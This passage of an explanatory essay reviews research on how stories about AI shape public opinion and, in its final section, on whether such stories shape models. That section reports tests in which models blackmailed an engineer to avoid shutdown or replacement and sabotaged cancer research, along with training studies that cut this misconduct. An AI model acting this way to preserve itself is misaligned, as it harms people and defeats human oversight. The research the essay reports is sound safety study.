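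The researchers then asked everyone how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. On a seven-point scale, people who had read the negative article gave answers 0.80 points lower than people who had read only the definition. The positive article raised answers half as much. The negative article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and slightly increased support for federal regulation, by 0.21 points.

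The first of these figures probably overstates how far people changed their minds, because the questions followed the same list of topics as the article. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not apply the same test to the group that had no article, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable. Still, the effects are too large to dismiss, and they suggest that a page of specific harms changes people's minds more than a sentence about the end of humanity.

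But the experiment used an article that looked like journalism and described things that could happen to the reader's job or children. It is therefore weak evidence about people who know they are watching fiction, much as Cantril could learn little about ordinary theatre audiences from interviewing radio listeners who mistook a play for a news bulletin.

Framing can change attitudes to AI even when the harm in question isn't frightening. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how 2,142 Americans responded to good and bad news about AI's effects on the environment. The good news made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidise the technology. In the experiment with the mock news articles, by contrast, the positive version did not reduce support for regulation.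 Responses evidently depend on the details of what people read, so it is risky to generalise about the effect of stories about AI.

### Does catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Many critics of the fear of superintelligence say it distracts people from the harm AI already does. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, experts made this complaint and blamed popular culture in particular. One said the thought experiments in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books make disaster very easy to talk about, but that disaster might not be the greatest risk.

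Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each person in the main groups saw five headlines with a few lines of text. One group saw only warnings that AI could destroy humanity, another only present problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third only benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

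Reading warnings of catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about this much if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest did not change.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment it rose slightly. The only result that fits the complaint came from the second, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They ran the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, partly to check this result, and the fall did not reappear. People thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

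This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that a person who starts worrying about extinction stops worrying about bias. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a person can rate both dangers highly, while a parliamentary committee has limited time to divide between them. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

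*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present problems, because attention to those problems has not declined during such talk and has sometimes grown. However, attention might have grown faster if people had not been discussing extinction.

The headlines were also brief, and the researchers measured opinions immediately after people read them. The experiments took place two years before AI agents broke into real companies, so warnings of catastrophe may sound less speculative to readers today.

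### People who watch science fiction

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) examined whether people who watch a lot of science fiction are more hostile to AI, as one might expect if films make people afraid of it. They studied the same 1,936 Americans who had taken part in the experiment with sentences and pictures, and interviewed 1,205 of them again about six months later.

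The researchers had first asked everyone what came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11 percent mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people, fewer than 2 percent, mentioned the Terminator or Skynet. Far more said something like "robots" or "computers". Those who mentioned science fiction were no more hostile to AI than other people. Watching science fiction did not predict support for AI in the first survey or a change in support by the second. People who followed technology news became more favourable towards AI, perhaps because the news at the time was mostly positive.

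The researchers found some effects from combinations of habits. Science-fiction fans who often talked about technology became less favourable to AI, while fans who followed technology news became more favourable. The researchers suggest that menacing films make better conversation than benign ones. This is plausible, but the combinations together explained less than one percent of the differences in people's later attitudes.

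Even a strong link would not have shown that viewing changes attitudes, because people choose what they watch. Someone who loves gadgets might watch science fiction and welcome AI for the same reason. In a 2024 survey of 1,015 Americans, people who watched more science fiction were more favourable to uploading human minds to computers, but few would attribute this to films making uploading look safe. Interviewing people twice helps to establish whether the viewing or the attitude came first, but it can't rule out a third factor, such as curiosity, that leads to both.

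Films could still affect attitudes to AI even though the survey found no link. It measured how often people watched science fiction, so it grouped fans of *The Terminator* with fans of *Star Trek*, which features the kindly android Data. If one kind of film makes people more wary and the other makes them less wary, the effects could cancel out.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). Of these, 228 thought AI could take over the world. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to think so than other respondents.

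The study did find differences between people who thought films and games depict AI realistically and people who did not. It describes the first group as 1.3 times more likely to believe that AI could take over the world, and nearly four times more likely to think they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI. These figures are ratios of odds, which make the differences sound larger than the percentages do. Of those who found the portrayals realistic, 24 percent believed in a takeover, compared with 19 percent of those who didn't. For affection, the shares were 42 and 15 percent, which makes the first group nearly three times as likely to say yes, rather than nearly four.

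Cause and effect could run either way here too. A person who already thinks a machine could love someone will probably find *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, more realistic than others do. The people who found such portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future, the opposite of what we would expect if believable films were frightening them.

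Later work has not settled the matter. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, a study that compared American attitudes in 2024 and 2025, found that people worried most about unintended consequences. It notes that the media increasingly dwell on AI's dangers, but leaves the question of whether media exposure causes such views to future studies.

### Machines that feel

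Wells's narrator found the Martians terrible partly because they had no feelings to appeal to. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, found that people are more disturbed by a machine that seems able to feel, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of feeling were what frightens people about machines.

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner tried to explain the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots are unsettling when they look almost human. They divided the mind into experience, the capacity to feel and sense, and agency, the capacity to plan and act. People who found a humanlike robot more unsettling than a mechanical one also thought it more capable of feeling. Since the robot's face might have caused both reactions, the psychologists also tested descriptions of machines that did not look human. According to *The eyes are the window to the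 uncanny valley*, a chapter from Gray's laboratory, people found a machine described as feeling "hunger, fear and other emotions" more unnerving than either an ordinary computer or one that could plan and control itself.

Gray and Wegner also found that people were unnerved by a man who could not feel. They concluded that people are disturbed when a mind isn't what they expect, and that people expect other humans to have feelings and machines to have none. This would explain why the pod people in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* frighten people by showing no emotion, while Sydney alarmed people by declaring its love.

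Most later tests have had similar results. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments in which people read short descriptions of a new generation of robots. Robots that could feel seemed eerier than robots that could plan ahead and control themselves, which in turn seemed eerier than robots described as mere tools. *Mind reading machines* summarizes this research as showing that people accept machines that can feel less readily and often find them eerier. In another study, however, people tended to find robots eerier the less they saw them as having a typical human mind, although the pattern was not consistent. The best predictor of eeriness in that study was that a robot seemed useless.

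These findings count against the idea that coldness makes a machine creepy. They are weaker evidence about whether people think cold machines are dangerous. Someone may find a tearful robot eerier than a chess program and still prefer not to put the chess program in charge of a hospital. Hunger and fear are also different from sympathy. Wells's Martians were hungry and had good reason to fear for their future, but neither feeling made them kinder. A better test would have people compare a machine that cares about people with one that doesn't, and say which they would trust with power.

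A lack of sympathy was originally meant to explain why a powerful mind might do harm. That explanation could be correct even if nobody found such a mind unsettling, and a dangerous machine would be a greater problem if it put everyone at ease than if it unsettled them.

### The imagination gap

Most of these studies examine whether stories change what people think of AI. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) examines whether they also affect which futures people can imagine. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 Budapest undergraduates aged 19 to 23. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was taking a scientific or technical degree, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

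Vicsek and Pinter asked the students to describe a very good and a very bad future involving AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen.

The students imagined bad futures easily, and about a third of them used films as shorthand, naming a title and trusting the interviewer to know the rest. Many thought first of *The Terminator*. When asked for a distant negative future, one student answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another described everything in flames and people fighting a kind of civil war against robots, then said this was probably from some film whose title he didn't know.

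The good futures were vaguer and much closer to present life. Health care and education would be better, and robots would cook, clean and wash the dishes. One student imagined a house where he could turn everything on and off by voice. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap, meaning that people can describe bad AI futures in detail, often with the help of films, but good ones only vaguely. Some students did describe a good future in detail, drawing on games, the news, their own ideas or the cheerful opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong.

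More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some who said the good future was easier may have been expressing a hope. One said it was easier because he wanted it to happen.

Science fiction came up without prompting in 50 of the 60 interviews. Eight students said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it. Students who disliked the genre had picked up its plots from jokes and conversation. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

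But most of the students thought science fiction contained some truth, greatly exaggerated. Only two thought it highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few had reacted against the gloom of the films and come to see AI more positively.

In the second round of interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own use of ChatGPT and similar tools. They talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions by machines. Students in the first round had often assumed that AI would not be truly creative for a long time, if ever, but this assumption had largely disappeared by the second. Some students thought the speed of progress made the films more plausible, while others thought using AI showed how exaggerated the films were. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for most of the differences between the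 rounds, but it may not explain all of them because the two rounds involved different students.

The study usefully separates what people can picture from what they believe. A survey that measured only opinions would show that most of these students were unconvinced by *The Terminator*, but not that they still used it whenever they had to describe something going wrong. This difference between picturing and believing may also explain why people mention films so often when they talk about AI, even if their real worry is their job.

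It is less clear that films caused the gap. Vicsek and Pinter think the students lacked ready-made stories about good futures, and several students agreed, pointing out that a film needs a conflict. But good futures may be harder to describe whatever the subject. Far more people can describe something from Dante's *Inferno* than from his *Paradiso*. Researchers could test whether science fiction is to blame by asking the same questions about a technology with no famous disaster films, or by interviewing people who grew up without Hollywood. Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that sixty students in one city can't show how common the gap is.

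They argue that the gap matters politically, because people are unlikely to work towards a future they can't picture. They also worry that people might dismiss a real danger because it sounds like the plot of a film. The interviews don't test either idea. The second deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it means frightening films could make the public less worried about AI than it should be.

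### Changing the stories

Several organisations have tried to change how the public pictures AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark co-founded in 2014 to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, has complained for years about the pictures that accompany news stories about AI. It says they typically show an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon and suggest that machines will become conscious or malevolent and rise up against us. The institute worries instead that a very capable machine whose goals differ from ours could do harm even without a body or any ill will.

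The experiment with Skynet and Ultron gives the institute little support, because the pictures alone did not change how people felt about AI. But it did not test the institute's complaint that such pictures mislead people about what the danger is, because participants did not have to explain the danger afterwards. Surveys do show that some people confuse AI with robots. When asked to describe AI in one word, 37 percent of people in Nader and colleagues' survey chose a word like "robot" or "android". *Scary Robots*, by Cave and Coughlan, describes an earlier British survey in which a quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. It would be easy to test whether a picture of a Terminator makes readers misunderstand an article about goals, and researchers should do so.

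In 2017 the institute released a frightening story of its own, *Slaughterbots*, to support a ban on autonomous weapons. The short film, made with Stuart Russell, shows swarms of tiny drones murdering students and politicians. The institute has also run contests for hopeful fiction. According to Vicsek and Pinter, contestants had to imagine a plausible and positive world in 2045 in which humanity had averted major crises. The contests are a sensible response to an imagination gap, but stories can help only if people come across them, and contest entries reach far fewer people than *The Matrix*.

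In 2025 Google announced AI on Screen, a programme with the production company Range Media Partners that pays for short films showing AI in a less nightmarish light. In one of the first, *Sweetwater*, a man visits his childhood home and finds a hologram of his dead mother. The *Robot & Frank* experiment suggests that such films could give viewers a clearer idea of a technology, and that this effect might last at least a couple of weeks. It doesn't show that viewers would want the technology more. Viewers who know that an AI company paid for a film may also discount it, just as some of the Budapest students reacted against films they thought too gloomy.

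Using films to calm people down could also mislead them. A more cheerful film might correct a mistake if AI is less dangerous than the public thinks, but it would spread one if AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Evidence that a story changes opinions can't show whether it makes them more accurate.

In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social problems, advises campaigners to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people could design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. The institute based this advice on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments involving 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024. But outside a survey, people hear several messages at once. When Bingaman and colleagues gave people both the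 hopeful and the frightening sentence, average support for AI was 2.55, close to the average among people who had read neither.

Others worry about how stories affect governments. In a 2017 law review article, the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued that too much attention to an AI apocalypse could distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Critics of science fiction go further and blame films for making policymakers think about an apocalypse. The experiments can't settle this because they studied members of the public, not policymakers. To show that fiction distorts policy, researchers would have to find a decision that would have been different, and better, without it.

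The best-known possible example of a film influencing AI policy is President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and that it gave him more to worry about. But Reed said Biden was already concerned, having seen fake images of himself and heard about voice cloning. The order required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models, but it also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, so any influence the film had doesn't seem to have kept the order from addressing present harms.

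## 2025 and 2026: do stories about hostile AI affect AI systems?

Developers train language models on text that includes many stories about hostile machines. Experiments have found that text about how AI systems behave can change how a model behaves, at least in tests. It is much less certain that science fiction caused any particular misconduct by a model.

### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. According to Fortune (2025), testers placed the model in a pretend company and gave it emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model then threatened to expose him.

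Anthropic later tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In one, an executive called Kyle plans to shut down the AI that monitors the company's email. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

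These figures don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in a real workplace. The testers gave it a goal, a threat to that goal, a damaging secret and few other options, and Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real use. Willison (2026) quotes one of Anthropic's alignment researchers as saying that the exercise was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The scenario's resemblance to a thriller is therefore partly deliberate, and it also resembles the stories of HAL and Skynet, which turn on people who try to disconnect them.

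### From stories to conduct

Shanahan and colleagues suggested that chatbots play characters learned in pretraining. If so, some of those characters are AIs that lie or kill to stay switched on. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises a similar proposal by Marks and colleagues, the persona selection model, in which later training selects and refines one character as the assistant.

Developers can't train that assistant for every situation. In a situation its later training didn't cover, it may act as pretraining taught it to predict an AI would.

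Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, because warnings about AI would help bring about the danger they describe. The machine would harm people because it had learned that machines do so, which is not one of the four usual explanations for why a powerful mind might do harm.

Something similar has happened at least once while a company was training a model for release. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Anthropic found that Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because it had trained on published transcripts of those experiments, which were not fiction. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

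### Teaching Claude Why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. The behaviour might have been a side effect of other training, such as training to make the model more capable. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining.

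They concluded that the third was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety data consisted of conversations, while the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act on its own. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, adds that the company ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model. Misconduct fell slightly, then levelled off. If the training had been rewarding blackmail, misconduct should have risen.

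The researchers suggested that Claude mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story and continued the story. To check this, they changed the AI's name in another scenario, in which the model has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under other, randomly chosen names, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

This is good evidence that the character matters, because a model that only worked out the best way to reach its goal would have no reason to act differently under another name. But the result doesn't show where the other character's habits came from. The model could have learned them from novels, news reports, essays about AI risk or accounts of human blackmailers.

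In the next experiment, the researchers took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of invented stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution. The stories weren't about blackmail or anything like the tests. The researchers then trained the model on ordinary conversations and compared it with one that hadn't been trained on the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less. Monitor.hr's *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, a second-hand summary in Croatian, reports that sabotage of cancer research fell from 65 to 45 percent, which may refer to this experiment.

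A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stories. In another, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of these stories showed an AI handling difficult everyday conversations, and the narration described what it was thinking and why. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether those details mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

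Training without stories also reduced misconduct. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations similar to those in the tests, and average misconduct across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, it fell to about 3 percent. It fell to about 1 percent with just three million tokens of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives careful advice.

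Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic. The company had changed many other things by then, so the stories can't be the only reason. It had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

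### What the headlines said

The experiments showed that adding good stories makes a model behave better. This doesn't show that bad stories had made it behave badly, because nobody took those stories out to test that. Kutasov and colleagues worded this part cautiously, writing that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. The public version doesn't mention science fiction.

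Anthropic said on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That could include research papers and opinion columns as well as stories. The headlines were less careful. *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) is one example, though the article says only that the company thinks it has found the reason. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), at least attributed the claim to Anthropic. The Next Web's headline said that Claude had learned to blackmail from stories, although the article said it was hard to say whether the explanation was complete.

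Elon Musk replied to Anthropic's post with "So it was Yud's fault?" (meaning Yudkowsky) and added, "Maybe me too" (Thubron, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*). Musk was joking, but if Anthropic's explanation is right, Yudkowsky's essays could affect AI systems as much as *The Terminator* does.

Vermes, in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, objects that Anthropic was blaming humanity's writing for its own poor training. This is partly fair, because Anthropic chose both the text and the training. But the company's post also admitted that its later training had not been improving the behaviour. The two explanations are compatible. The weakness in later training, which Anthropic can fix, would explain why the model fell back on old habits. The text would explain why those habits were bad, since it includes decades of science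 fiction that Anthropic can't change.

### Changing what a model reads

A more direct test is to train similar models on different text from the start. Tice and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with discussion of AI filtered out. They trained other models on ordinary text plus invented documents, with some models getting documents about AI systems that behave badly and others getting documents about AI systems that behave well.

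The researchers then gave the models thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. The second column covers questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, and the third covers the main questions after the models were trained as assistants.

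| What the model read | Main questions | Questions with no matching documents | Main questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 41 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Bad-AI documents added only at the end | 74 | 68 | 48 |
| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9 | 6 | 12 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models worse. But the filter removed factual writing as well as fiction, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

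The effect of the bad documents is harder to interpret. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the model that scored 51 may have had no tendency either way. On the questions without matching documents, adding bad documents throughout made no difference. Adding them only at the end had a clear effect, and that model chose the bad answers more than half the time.

Surprisingly, after assistant training, the model trained on bad documents throughout made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they cite other work suggesting that some exposure to toxic text helps a model learn what to avoid.

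The good documents had the largest and most consistent effect, but they may not be necessary. OLMo 3, an open model of about the same size from another developer, made bad choices 14 percent of the time under the conditions in the third column.

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, rewriting old novels to include a good AI. They gave Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than short, article-like documents about what an AI should do in a crisis. The researchers suggest that fiction spends too many words on plot and scenery, or that small models can't apply the lesson of a gentle story to a serious decision. The documents also resembled the test questions more closely. Kutasov and colleagues had better results with fiction, perhaps because they used much larger models and stories that explained the AI's decisions. *Better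 Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) calls for improving the stories that AI systems learn from, but the results from the rewritten novels suggest that adding a friendly AI to the background of a story may not be enough.

The models in this study were far less capable than the ones people use. They also answered multiple-choice questions, a very different task from deciding whether to send a threatening email.

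### Does later training matter more?

The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which advanced AI goes badly wrong, and some readers told the group that it might be helping to cause the disaster. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining influences a model's values less than later training does. For example, Claude's pretraining data includes stories about the Terminator, but Claude mostly behaves like a helpful assistant. The group expects later training to matter even more as companies spend more on it, and worries that rewarding success at difficult tasks will teach models to seek power regardless of the stories in their pretraining data.

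It also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment that trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often cheats at its tasks. The model then cheated more, but nearly all of the increase disappeared after ordinary training in how to behave. A reader replied that such training doesn't help in situations it never covered, where the model falls back on the characters it learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail in essentially the same way.

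In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can overrule such documents. They invented a job in which a model chooses crews for trading ships, and trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter even when that costs more. They then trained it on examples in which the cheapest choice also followed the charter. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. But when 2 percent of the training examples, 164 out of 8,192, favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

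This fragility is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by training it on stories with good values. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through further training, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction. The influence of bad stories should be fragile too, since documents that praised profit also lost much of their influence after a few contrary examples. A few good examples might therefore counteract the influence of a lot of science fiction, provided developers think of the right situations.

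### What to do about the stories

A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article thought the idea was mistaken. The writer argued that fictional AIs resist being switched off because anything with a goal has reason to, and that real ones will do so for the same reason. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, and the blackmailing models did reason this way. One wrote that it had to prevent its decommissioning, which would end its ability to serve its goal. But this doesn't show that the writer is right, because the argument is all over the internet and the model could have learned it there.

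Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the question, told Transformer that real cases of AI misconduct match earlier predictions suspiciously well. The people who made the predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the predictions may have helped cause the misconduct. Turner thinks that last mechanism is probably real but called the problem "pretty hypothetical".

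Even if stories about hostile AI do affect AI systems, that doesn't mean people should stop writing warnings. The AI Futures Project points out that one more scenario adds very little to the text that models learn from, while it may persuade human readers to prepare. Developers can also leave such writing out of a model's training data while keeping it available to people, or label it as an example of bad conduct. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for removing discussions of security measures in particular from training data. An AI trying to get round those measures would then have to work out its own method, and might make mistakes that people could catch.

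In Tice and colleagues' study, removing discussion of AI helped much less than adding good examples, many of which showed an AI considering something harmful and deciding against it. The AI Futures Project compares relying on either method to being locked in a self-driving car that chooses its destination from everything people have ever written, and begging them not to mention Death Valley. It hopes nobody will ever have to rely on these methods.
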